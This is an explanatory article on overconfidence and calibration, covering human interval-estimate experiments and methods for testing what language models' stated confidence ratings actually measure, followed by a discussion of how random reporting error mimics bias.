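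Thinking about the extremes first doesn't seem to be enough to improve calibration. Mandel and colleagues ran three experiments with 550 participants. Some participants gave a best estimate before the lowest and highest plausible values, and others gave it afterward. The order didn't affect how well calibrated the intervals were.

### Accuracy against informativeness

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that people treat a request for an interval as a request for a guess, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as true. A host who asks when a guest will arrive would rather hear "around half past five" than "between five and eight", which is more likely to be right but much less useful. On this view, people answer the evaluator as they would answer the host and largely ignore the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence interval".

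In their model, a false answer is worth nothing and a true answer is worth more the more alternatives it rules out. The expected value of an answer is

V = P × Jʳ

where P is the chance that the answer is true, r is the share of the alternatives it rules out, and J is how much the person values being informative. At J = 1, only truth matters.

Suppose someone is estimating the population of the United Kingdom in steps of ten million, up to 100 million. They give a 5% chance to 40–50 million, 20% to 50–60, 40% to 60–70, 20% to 70–80, 10% to 80–90 and 5% to 90–100. Some of the ranges they could offer are:

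| Range (millions) | Chance of being right | Alternatives ruled out | Value at J = 2 | Value at J = 4 | Value at J = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 60% | 80% | 1.04 | 1.82 | **6.59** |
| 50–80 | 80% | 70% | 1.30 | **2.11** | 6.51 |
| 50–90 | 90% | 60% | **1.36** | 2.07 | 5.43 |
| 40–100 | 100% | 40% | 1.32 | 1.74 | 3.31 |

The person's beliefs are the same in every column, but the best answer narrows from a 90% interval to a 60% one as J rises. Even perfectly calibrated people would look overconfident if they gave these answers.

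The same model explains why the format matters. "50 to 70 million" is more informative than "50 to 90 million", so people asked for a range have a reason to make it narrow. Asking for each bound separately removes that reason, because a lower bound of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million; each is a complete answer to the question. Asking people how many of their intervals are right also removes it, because "nine" is no more informative than "six".

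Dorst and Mandelkern consider the required values of J modest. If three candidates have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, naming the favorite instead of saying that one of the top two will win already takes a J of about 6. In the population example, a J above about 3.2 makes the range too narrow, but narrowing it to a 60% interval takes a J of about 18. Explaining the hit rates in real experiments may therefore require a stronger preference for informativeness than the election example suggests. The exact J required depends on the shape of the person's beliefs, and nobody has measured J separately from the answers it is meant to explain.

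Experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster in 1995 give the argument some direct support. Yaniv and Foster told people that the US government had spent $22.5 billion on education in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, $20–40 billion or $18–20 billion. About 80% chose the second, although it excluded the true figure. People value precision when they judge other people's estimates. But the researchers hadn't asked for 90% certainty, so the experiment can't show that people would ignore such a request.

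Cevolani and Coraci (2025), in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, defend choosing the narrow range with a measure of closeness to the truth. They take the average distance between the true value and every point in the range, divide it by the number of possible values, and subtract the result from one. With 100 possible values, the range of $18–20 billion, which misses the true value, scores 0.96, while the range of $20–40 billion, which contains it, scores 0.92. Cevolani and Coraci suggest that people who don't know the true value choose the range with the highest expected score.

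This rule can't explain the widths people choose, because people who followed it would always give a single number. The expected score of a range is the average of the expected scores of its points, so no range can have a higher expected score than its best point. In Cevolani and Coraci's simulations, the highest-scoring answers are single numbers.

The simulations also overstate how much expected score a person loses by giving a 90% interval as requested. Cevolani and Coraci measure an interval's confidence level by the share of possible values it covers, even when some values are much likelier than others. For a belief centered on 30 with a standard deviation of 1, they list the range 29–33 as a 5% interval because it covers five of the 100 values. Someone with that belief should be about 94% sure that the range contains the true value. The range's expected score is 0.98, against a maximum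 of 0.99, so a person with fairly precise knowledge could give a genuine 90% interval while losing almost no expected score.

A more basic objection is that the evaluator asked for 90%, so people who understand the phrase and are paid to be calibrated have no reason to give a conversational answer. Dorst replies that most experiments don't pay people in a way that makes an honest 90% interval the best response. Paying for every hit encourages enormous ranges, and paying people for being right nine times in ten encourages them to give nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss.

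A scoring rule can avoid both problems. Suppose the respondent loses one point for each unit of width and another 20 points for each unit by which the truth falls outside the range. Raising the upper bound by one unit loses one point but saves 20 if the truth lies above it, so it improves the expected score if the chance of that is more than 5%. The same is true of lowering the lower bound, so the best range leaves out 5% at each end, which makes it a 90% interval. If people understood this rule and still missed half the time, a preference for informative answers would not explain the misses.

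Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people are misunderstanding the question but think the habit behind the mistake is sensible. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), Dorst makes the related claim that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong someone's judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. An evaluator can remain neutral about rationality, because a builder who needs a range for next year's costs will be let down by one that misses half the time, however sensible the habit behind it. But the remedy is different if the forecaster didn't know that the builder wanted a safe range.

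*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) offers a rival explanation, that people don't consider all the ways they could be wrong. This could also explain why asking for each bound separately helps, since thinking about each one may bring new possibilities to mind. But it doesn't easily explain why people expect only six of their ten 90% intervals to be right. The informativeness account easily explains that expectation, but not why fewer than six intervals usually turn out to be right.

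### Evidence that some overprecision remains

Researchers can test whether people's ranges are really too narrow by using quantities about which everyone has the same information. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013), in *True overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked students, professional traders and investment bankers for intervals on general-knowledge questions, real financial time series and artificially generated charts. They then calculated the probability each interval covered. For example, if the next value on a chart has a standard deviation of 10, a correct 90% interval extends about 16 either side of the middle. Someone who goes only 10 either side has covered 68%, whether or not the next value falls inside.

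Glaser and colleagues found overconfidence even on the charts, where no one could know more than anyone else, and the same people tended to be the most overconfident each time. This is good evidence that differences in knowledge don't explain the narrow ranges. It is weaker evidence against misreading, because participants still had to give an interval at a set level, and people who consistently read "90%" as "a reasonable range" would produce the same results.

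*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (Mannes and Moore, 2013) avoided this problem by never asking for an interval. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly selected days. On some trials, they earned lottery tickets for estimates close to the truth in either direction. On others, only correct guesses and overestimates counted, or only correct guesses and underestimates.

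The less sure people are of the temperature, the further they should shift their estimates toward the safer side, so the size of the shift shows how precise they think their knowledge is. In a simpler version, suppose each degree of underestimation is penalized three times as heavily as a degree of overestimation. The best estimate is then the one that the respondent thinks has a 75% chance of being at or above the truth, which on a normal curve is 0.67 standard deviations above the middle. Someone who adds two degrees is acting as if their errors had a standard deviation of about three degrees. If the standard deviation is actually six, they should have added four.

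Mannes and Moore's participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough given what they knew. Misreading "90%" can't explain this. Misunderstanding the payments might, since the students in Pittsburgh also chose badly between lottery tickets when they knew all the probabilities. But Mannes and Moore report that subjective confidence drove the effect, which would be surprising if participants were only confused about the tickets. Theirs is the strongest experimental evidence on this question for genuine overprecision.

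Another approach is to have people spread probability over all the possible values. They then have no reason to narrow a range to make it more informative, yet overprecision persists. The students in Moore and Healy's quiz experiment did this for their own scores and were still too certain by about 17 points. That is well below the 30 to 50 points typical of interval questions, though the quantities being estimated also differed.

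*Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, argues that people know their knowledge is limited but don't know how to include this in the probability distributions they give. Suppose someone thinks daily temperatures in a city vary around the monthly average with a standard deviation of five degrees, and their uncertainty about that average also has a standard deviation of five degrees. Together, the two give a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 degrees. If the person allows only for the daily variation, their 90% interval will contain the day's temperature about 76% of the time.

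Haran and colleagues recommended the distribution format in 2010 as a way to reduce overprecision, but Hu and Simmons (2019) found that constructing such a distribution usually makes people more overconfident. If a wish to be informative caused all the overprecision in interval tests, replacing the interval with a distribution should have helped more reliably.

In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance events with known probabilities, and the distributions people gave were too wide rather than too narrow. Overprecision seems to appear when people have to judge the limits of their own knowledge, as with the length of the Nile but not the roll of a die.

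### The expected-hits test

An evaluator can check whether people have taken in the requested confidence level by randomly assigning them to different levels, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, while keeping the questions and all other wording the same. Each person should see only one level, as with alternative wordings of a question.

After the last interval, the evaluator asks, "How many of your ten intervals do you think contain the true value?" Asking earlier could change the intervals. Some people will remember the 90% instruction and write "nine" to seem consistent, so it helps to say that any number from zero to ten is acceptable. To check whether asking for a count lowers the estimate, a random half of each group can instead rate their confidence in each interval, on a scale that should start at 0%. Mandel and colleagues' scale started at 50%, so it couldn't record the lower levels of confidence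 that Teigen and Jørgensen found.

Suppose one respondent in the 90% group gives these intervals:

| Question | Interval | True value | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Nile (km) | 5,000–7,000 | 6,650 | Yes |
| Height of Mont Blanc (m) | 4,000–4,500 | 4,808 | No |
| Year of Mozart's birth | 1750–1780 | 1756 | Yes |
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 1880–1910 | 1869 | No |
| Diameter of the Moon (km) | 2,000–3,000 | 3,474 | No |
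| Bones in an adult human body | 180–220 | 206 | Yes |
| Height of the Eiffel Tower (m) | 280–350 | 330 | Yes |
| Length of an elephant's pregnancy (months) | 12–18 | 22 | No |
| Atomic number of gold | 70–90 | 79 | Yes |
| Distance from London to New York (km) | 6,000–7,500 | 5,570 | No |

Five intervals contain the truth, so the usual confidence gap is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The respondent expected six hits. The gap then divides into two parts:

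requested level − hit rate = (requested level − expected hit rate) + (expected hit rate − hit rate)

40 = (90 − 60) + (60 − 50) = 30 + 10

The 30 points come from the respondent giving ranges that they didn't believe were 90% intervals. The other 10 may be genuine overconfidence, but one person's ten answers can't establish that. If each interval independently had a 60% chance of being right, five or fewer would be right in 37% of tests, so the result is almost no evidence that the respondent's own estimate was too high. If each had a 90% chance, this would happen in about one in 600 tests, so the result is strong evidence that these weren't 90% intervals.

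With 100 respondents at each level, the results might look like this, again using invented figures:

| Requested level | Average width, 50% group = 1 | Expected hits | Actual hits | Gap from request | Gap from expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.8 | 4.8 | +2 | +10 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 6.0 | 4.9 | +21 | +11 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 6.2 | 5.0 | +40 | +12 |

If people had taken the levels literally, the widths would have been about 1.5 at 70% and 2.4 at 90%, but the widths and the expected hits hardly changed. In the 90% group, 28 of the 40 points come from the gap between the requested level and the hits people expected, and 12 come from people overrating their intervals. An evaluator who tested only the 50% group would have reported nearly perfect calibration and missed that its members overrated their intervals by 10 points.

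The evaluator can then remind people in the 90% group of the request and let them widen their ranges until they expect nine hits. If they now expect 8.9 hits and get 7.6, the gap is 13 points, about the same as before, so they are still overconfident even when they try to give 90% intervals. If they had got 8.8 hits, the evaluator would have much less reason to call them overconfident. If many people refuse to widen ranges that they admit are too narrow, they probably object to giving vague answers. The evaluator can test this by explaining that the ranges are for someone who needs to be safe.

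## Checking what a language model's stated confidence means

People in the interval experiments at least had a range in mind when they wrote it down, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a language model. Its output may contain no readable number, nearly the same number every time, or a number that rates something other than the chance that its answer is right. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because a rating has to exist and vary before anyone can interpret it.

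### Missing and unreadable ratings

Evaluators usually have a program extract the confidence rating from each response. The parse rate, which is the share of responses in which the program finds a rating, can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested small open models on five datasets with several versions of each prompt. Under one rewording, the program found a rating in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's responses on one dataset, 0.6% on another and 4.6% on a third. Under three other wordings, the same model had a parse rate of at least 80% in 12 of 15 combinations of wording and dataset. One prompt had failed almost completely, but averaging over the wordings gives a parse rate of 60% to 70%, which suggests that the model sometimes leaves out the number.

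Dropping responses with unreadable confidence ratings can bias the confidence gap. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven open models 524 trivia questions. The ratings were unreadable in 18.8% of responses with a right answer and 10.1% of those with a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and loses ratings at those rates. About 57 right and 27 wrong answers remain, so measured accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. If mean confidence stays the same, the gap rises by two points.

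A scoring program can also miss the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* had five models reason before answering a multiple-choice science test, then scored them with a program that read only the first character of each response. That character usually began a word such as "The" or "Let", so average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When another program searched the same responses for a final answer, accuracy was 76%. The first program's scores would have overstated the confidence gap by about 60 points.

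Sometimes a model gives a readable response but has done a different task. Cacioli also asked for confidence in ten labeled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly in this format, compared with 59% to 76% when asked for confidence as a percentage. The prompt opened by telling the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without any reasoning or explanation. There was no answer above yet, so the models probably picked a class and never answered the trivia question. Any confidence gap calculated from those responses would mostly reflect task misreading.

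### Ratings that hardly vary

When Cacioli asked the seven models to give their confidence as a percentage, their ratings were nearly all alike. Six of them gave at least 95% on more than 87% of the readable trials.

Cacioli calls such ratings invalid rather than miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives confidence ratings of 95%, 80% and 65% to three groups of answers, and gets 75%, 60% and 45% of them right. It is overconfident by 20 points in every group, but the evaluator can subtract 20 points from each rating to get a useful measure. If a model instead rates every answer 95%, no later correction to the ratings can show which answers are more likely to be right.

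Cacioli screens for this with a procedure adapted from clinical personality tests, which check that a set of responses is usable before interpreting the scores. The screen counts ratings of 50% or more as high and the rest as low. A model fails if more than 95% of its ratings fall in one group, if it gives fewer than three different ratings, or if at least 95% of its wrong answers have a high rating. All seven models failed, and two never gave a rating below 50%.

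But the 50% cutoff is too crude. The respondent in the running example gave only ratings of 60%, 80% and 100%, and would fail the screen even though those ratings distinguish right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69. On two-option questions, a calibrated respondent never needs to give a rating below 50%. Cacioli's models had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68, so the best of them did almost as well as the running example. The concentration of ratings at the top of the scale is better evidence of a problem, because the AUROC then depends on the few answers with lower ratings and a user learns almost nothing about the rest. An evaluator can report the AUROC together with the share of answers that received the most common rating.

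The models may have had more information than their stated confidence reflected. Confidence averaged over the seven models had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. Cacioli therefore blames the minimal prompt for failing to bring out this information, and leaves open whether a richer prompt would do better.

A different scale might help. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings than the usual 0 to 100. But when the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed bunched near 100. A rating of 90 should mean much less confidence when 60 means none, so the models' failure to adjust much looks like a habit of writing high numbers.

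### Changing the response scale

Ratings that vary may still depend on the format the evaluator asks for. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, each with at most seven billion parameters, for their confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100, and the second was one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, the model could answer or pass, and it gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and got zero for a pass. The researchers decided in advance that rank correlations of at least 0.60 would show that the formats measured the same thing.

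| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 0–100 scale and labels | 0.126 |
| 0–100 scale and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of variation on the 0–100 scale. The models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which limits how strongly these ratings can correlate with other measures. But the labels and the answer-or-pass choice also agreed only weakly with each other, although one of the five models used two of the labels almost exclusively.

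The passes conflict more directly with the stated numbers. If p is the chance of being right, answering gains p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is positive when p is above 67% and equals 0.7 when p is 90%. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more, about 3,500 in all. Either they didn't account for the scoring, or their "90" didn't mean a 90% chance of being right. An evaluator could test which by varying the penalty. Answering gains points on average above 50% confidence if a wrong answer loses one point, above 80% if it loses four, and above 90% if it loses nine, so a model that accounts for the scoring should pass more often as the penalty rises.

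Agreement between confidence measures can also be an artifact of the analysis. In the same study, the raw stated ratings correlated at only 0.086 with a measure taken from the models' internal activity. After the researchers recalibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the correlation across all sets rose to 0.83, mostly because recalibration gives both measures high values on easy sets and low values on hard ones. To learn whether two measures agree about individual answers, an evaluator should compare them within one question set.

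### Changing only the wording

Rewording the request without changing the scale had much smaller effects in two recent models. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for the probability that each of their own trivia answers was right. They then asked again in different words, and once more for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%.

| Model | New request | Average change in rating | Ratings that crossed 80% |
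|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Reworded | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reworded | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be wrong, instead of right, is a good test for a habit of writing high numbers. A model that writes "90%" whatever the question would appear 90% confident in its answer under the original request and 10% confident under the reversed one. The actual changes averaged only 4 to 7 points, so both models understood the direction of the scale.

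Some of the change may be ordinary variation between requests. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked Claude and Gemini models for their confidence repeatedly and found an average spread of 1 to 13 points, depending on the model and the question set. Repeating the original request would show how much change to expect without rewording. This check matters more for Sonnet than for DeepSeek, because Meyer and colleagues ran DeepSeek on a setting that removes most randomness.

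The timing of a request for confidence can matter more than its wording. When DeepSeek stated its confidence along with the answer, its ECE was 2.9 points, compared with 13.3 when Meyer and colleagues asked afterward. For Sonnet, the figures were 4.8 and 7.5 points. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these estimates are rough.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence was even steadier. They gave 11 models ten versions of the instructions for answering a question. On two of the four question sets, a model's ratings of equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across the versions. But the changes were mild, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question", and a model that always gives the same rating would pass this test perfectly.

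Xia and colleagues therefore also tested whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared the ratings of answers with the same meaning and answers with different meanings. On the same two question sets, a difference in meaning changed the rating by only about 3 to 7 points. The ratings may have depended mostly on how hard the question was and little on the answer given. Such ratings can still score well. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same rating, the chance of getting that question right, and obtained an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 0.83.

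A model's average confidence seems to change less with the response format than its ratings of individual answers do. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked five small models to state their confidence on a hard ten-option test, first as a decimal between 0 and 1 and then as a percentage. All five were overconfident in both formats, and for four of them the results differed by less than 10 points. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that such a model is overconfident on a given test without knowing which answers it is most confident in.

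### Larger and newer models

Most of the worst results come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but larger models can have the same problems. Kumaran found that on one hard test, more than 98% of the ratings from Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, were exactly 100. The model's ratings varied enough to analyze when Kumaran asked for one of ten labeled classes instead. Xia and colleagues tested models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and found that ratings became slightly steadier and more sensitive to the answer as model size increased, but not consistently.

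Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, the models in these studies closest to the current frontier, did much better. The confidence they stated with their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. But they got more than 90% of the trivia questions right, and results can differ on harder questions. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, a Claude model answered 51% of graduate-level science questions correctly, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.58, not far above chance. Its ratings also varied most from one request to the next on those questions.

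### Whose answer the model is rating

A model's confidence rating can depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on multiple-choice questions, placing an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The models gave the same answer a higher confidence rating when it appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a label from "very low" to "very high".

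GPT-5.2 had differences of 11 and 22 points, so the effect isn't confined to small or open models. It also doesn't always shrink as models grow. For percentages, the difference was 8 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 2 in the larger one, but 12 points in the smaller Gemma 3 model and 32 in the larger one.

Some difference would be reasonable, because a model that usually answers well has reason to be more confident in its own answer than in a stranger's. But the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, one at a time, including options it would never have chosen. If the models took these to be their own answers, they were relying on a false premise the researchers had supplied, which would be closer to task misreading than to poor self-knowledge. The difference also appeared on questions without answer options, averaging 10 points for school mathematics and 17 for an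 open-ended version of the original test.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which reduced calibration error in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. On the multiple-choice test, this improvement was almost inevitable. Only one of the four options is right, so any change that lowers all of an overconfident model's ratings brings them closer to 25%, the share of options that are right. On the trivia questions, lower ratings would have increased DeepSeek Flash's calibration error, because it was already underconfident when asked afterward.

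### Asking before there is an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked for confidence without any answer to rate. They gave three models from 2024 science questions in sets of ten. In one condition, the models answered all ten and estimated how many they had got right. In another, they only estimated how many they could get right, and answered the questions separately. The researchers also tried the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence rating together. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, the ECE in percentage points was:

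| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then a count | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since both use sets of ten. Leaving out the answers reduced the error for all three models, by as much as 25 points for Claude.

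This doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged themselves better. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right and had been almost perfectly calibrated with the usual method, leaving out the answers raised their ECE to 17 points. Lowering every estimate would also improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's estimates clearly followed its accuracy from one question set to another.

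An estimate made before answering is also about the model's ability on those questions, not about one particular answer. An evaluator who wants to know which answers to trust needs a rating of each answer, even if the ability estimate has the lower ECE.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to respond as an expert or a layman. The models stated higher confidence as an expert and lower confidence as a layman, but their accuracy was about the same. They may have been estimating how often a layman would be right, which is a sensible reading of the instruction. An evaluator who wants the model's confidence in its own answers should leave such roles out of the prompt.

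### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran found that confidence ratings predict whether a model will show or withhold an answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct. The comparison used two AUROCs, one for each outcome. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the show-or-withhold decision was higher by an average of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

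Ratings could predict decisions better than they predict correctness even if they were honest estimates of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70% and gives the rest, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, but not correctness, because some answers rated 90% will be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could predict. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that the ratings largely express a readiness to commit to the answer.

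False beliefs could produce the same pattern. A model that mistakes some of its wrong answers for correct ones would rate them highly and also stand by them. The remainder would then predict its decisions without predicting correctness, even though the model was trying to rate correctness. Changing the stakes could separate these explanations. If the evaluator says beforehand that a mistake would have serious consequences, the model's readiness to commit to an answer should fall, but its estimate of whether the answer is right should stay the same.

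There is good evidence that confidence affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to pass. They then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that distinguished its high-confidence from its low-confidence responses. The model passed on 66.5% of questions when they pushed toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed toward high confidence. They defined confidence by token probabilities, but Kumaran's separate study of Gemma 4 found that a direction specific to stated confidence also changed the model's decisions.

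Kumaran and colleagues also found a clear case of a model failing to respond to an instruction as intended. They told Gemma 3 to answer only if it was more than T% confident and to pass if it was less, with T ranging from 0 to 100. At the top of that range it should pass almost every time, because it can't be more than 100% confident. With the original wording, it passed on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% and on only 34.4% above that. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this for extreme confidence. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma passed on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. Its knowledge was the same, so the wording had caused much of the apparent confidence.

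Even a model that responds to the threshold may not apply it literally. When GPT-4o's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or pass at a threshold of about 46% rather than 80%. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence is below the stated threshold, but an evaluator can still test whether the model passes more often on the questions it would get wrong.

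### High numbers learned in training

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant through further training. If that training teaches a habit of stating high numbers, base models should have less of it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found this difference in all six models. In the chat format, the ECE of the larger Llama 3.1's percentages rose from 17 points before the extra training to 41 after it, and the larger Gemma 3's rose from 52 to 68. The base models' errors were often large already, so the extra training doesn't account for all of the overconfidence.

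In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of overconfidence inside two models with three billion parameters each. They replaced a model's wrong answers with the right ones, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. In some cases where the model had been highly confident in its wrong answer, its confidence fell sharply after the change. The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network raised the confidence rating. At least eight of the ten most important parts were the same across question sets. Adjusting the top ten reduced the ECE on one set from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other.

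The same parts were involved across subjects, which supports a general habit, since a lack of knowledge would presumably vary more by subject. The improvement in ECE is weaker evidence that the models could have judged their answers well without the habit, because ECE would also fall if the adjustment simply replaced one high number with a lower one for every answer, as with the respondent who wrote 72% beside all 100 answers.

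### Telling misreading, habit and poor self-knowledge apart

A few tests on the same answers can help identify why a model's stated confidence is too high:

| Test | Task misreading | Habit of stating high numbers | Poor self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the request more plainly | The gap shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Ask for the chance that the answer is wrong | Depends on the misreading | Still a high number | A low number that fits the original rating |
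| Offer a pass, with a penalty for errors | Passes may ignore the penalty | More passes on wrong answers than right ones | Passes equally common on right and wrong answers |
| Check token probabilities and repeated answers | May distinguish right from wrong | Distinguish right from wrong better than the ratings do | Don't distinguish right from wrong |

The evaluator should keep the model's answer fixed while changing the request for confidence, because otherwise a new rating may reflect a new answer. If the model can pass, the evaluator also needs the answers it gave when it couldn't, to see which of the questions it skipped it would have got right.

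Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. The evaluator then lets it pass on questions, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The model passes on 25 questions. If it originally got only 10 of those right, its accuracy was 40% on the questions it passed on and 80% on the other 75, and passing raises its score from 10 points (70 − 60) to 30 (60 − 30). In that case, the model evidently had information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect, which points to a habit of stating high numbers. If it originally got 17 or 18 of the 25 right, about the same proportion as on the whole test, its choice of questions to pass on shows no such information, which points to poor self-knowledge.

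A model can have more than one of these problems. In the first case, it still gets only 80% of the questions it answers right while stating 95% confidence. The pass option alone can't show how much of that 15-point gap comes from habit.

Published results suggest that the mix of causes differs between models. The small Qwen models passed on questions despite confidence ratings of 90 or more, which suggests that they habitually state high numbers or misunderstood one of the requests. Results from the reversed request make such a crude habit unlikely in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Some of DeepSeek's errors look more like poor self-knowledge, since it repeated them every time the researchers asked again.

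Better prompts can't help much if the model has no usable information about which of its answers are wrong. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. The predictor's AUROC was 0.59 at best, about the same as the 0.62 for token probabilities. A more sophisticated method might find more, but on these questions there was little sign of hidden information that a different prompt could bring out.

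## Separating random error and question selection from bias

A respondent can pass every check so far and still have a calibration curve that looks like overconfidence. People's confidence reports vary randomly, and test writers rarely choose their questions at random. Either can distort the curve even when the respondent's beliefs are perfectly calibrated, so an evaluator needs to know how much of the gap they could explain before attributing the rest to bias.

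### Random error in a calibrated respondent

Suppose a respondent has only two levels of belief. They are 60% sure of 100 answers and get 60 of them right, and they are 90% sure of another 100 and get 90 right. But one time in five, at random, they write down the other percentage.

| | Reported as 60% | Reported as 90% | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed at 60% | 80 answers, 48 right | 20 answers, 12 right | 66% |
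| Believed at 90% | 20 answers, 18 right | 80 answers, 72 right | 84% |
| Hit rate | 66% | 84% | |

The evaluator sees only the reported confidence. Answers reported at 90% are right 84% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, and those reported at 60% are right 66% of the time, which looks like underconfidence. The ECE is 6 points. The confidence gap is still zero, because mean reported confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

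An evaluator who could see the beliefs and grouped the answers by them would instead find apparent underconfidence, because beliefs of 90% produce an average report of 84%.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) uses this reversal to explain why two lines of research contradicted each other. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions usually averaged the reports at each objective probability, and found people too cautious. Calibration researchers grouped answers by the reported probability and found people overconfident. Erev et al. reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which only random error disturbs people's true judgments.

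Random error can also create a confidence gap when most beliefs lie near one end of the scale. Suppose the same respondent takes a hard test, with 80 beliefs at 60% and 20 at 90%. They get 66 answers right, but their mean report is 69.6% because they misreport more low beliefs as high than high beliefs as low. On an easy test, with 20 beliefs at 60% and 80 at 90%, they get 84 right and their mean report is 80.4%. They look overconfident by 3.6 points on the hard test and underconfident by 3.6 on the easy one, although their beliefs are perfectly calibrated on both. Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect.

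### Testing for bias beyond error

Budescu et al. (1997) developed a method for testing whether random error alone explains overconfidence. It draws on a model by Thomas Wallsten and Claudia González-Vallejo that separates a person's underlying judgment from the variable response they give. The researchers predict the results if people were perfectly calibrated but made random errors, then compare this prediction with the actual results. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond what random error would produce. That result doesn't rule out an effect of question selection, and Juslin and colleagues list the study among those that used difficult questions.

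The prediction depends on an accurate estimate of the random error in the reports. The most direct way to estimate it is to ask for confidence in the same answers twice. In the two-level example, the two reports differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. An evaluator who sees 32% of the reports change can therefore infer an error rate of 20% and predict a hit rate of 84% for answers reported at 90%. If only 76 of 100 such answers are right, the hit rate is eight points below the prediction. Sampling error on 100 answers is about 3.7 points, so this would be fairly good evidence of bias.

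The evaluator can use a simpler check for real respondents, who use many numbers. The evaluator groups the answers by the first report, then compares each group's hit rate with the average of its second reports. Errors that put an answer in the 90% group the first time won't recur systematically the second time, so the second average is a better estimate of what the respondent believes. This works only if the errors at each level of belief average zero, which they don't near the ends of the scale. In the two-level example, the second reports in the 90% group average 80.4%, so the respondent would look underconfident by 3.6 points.

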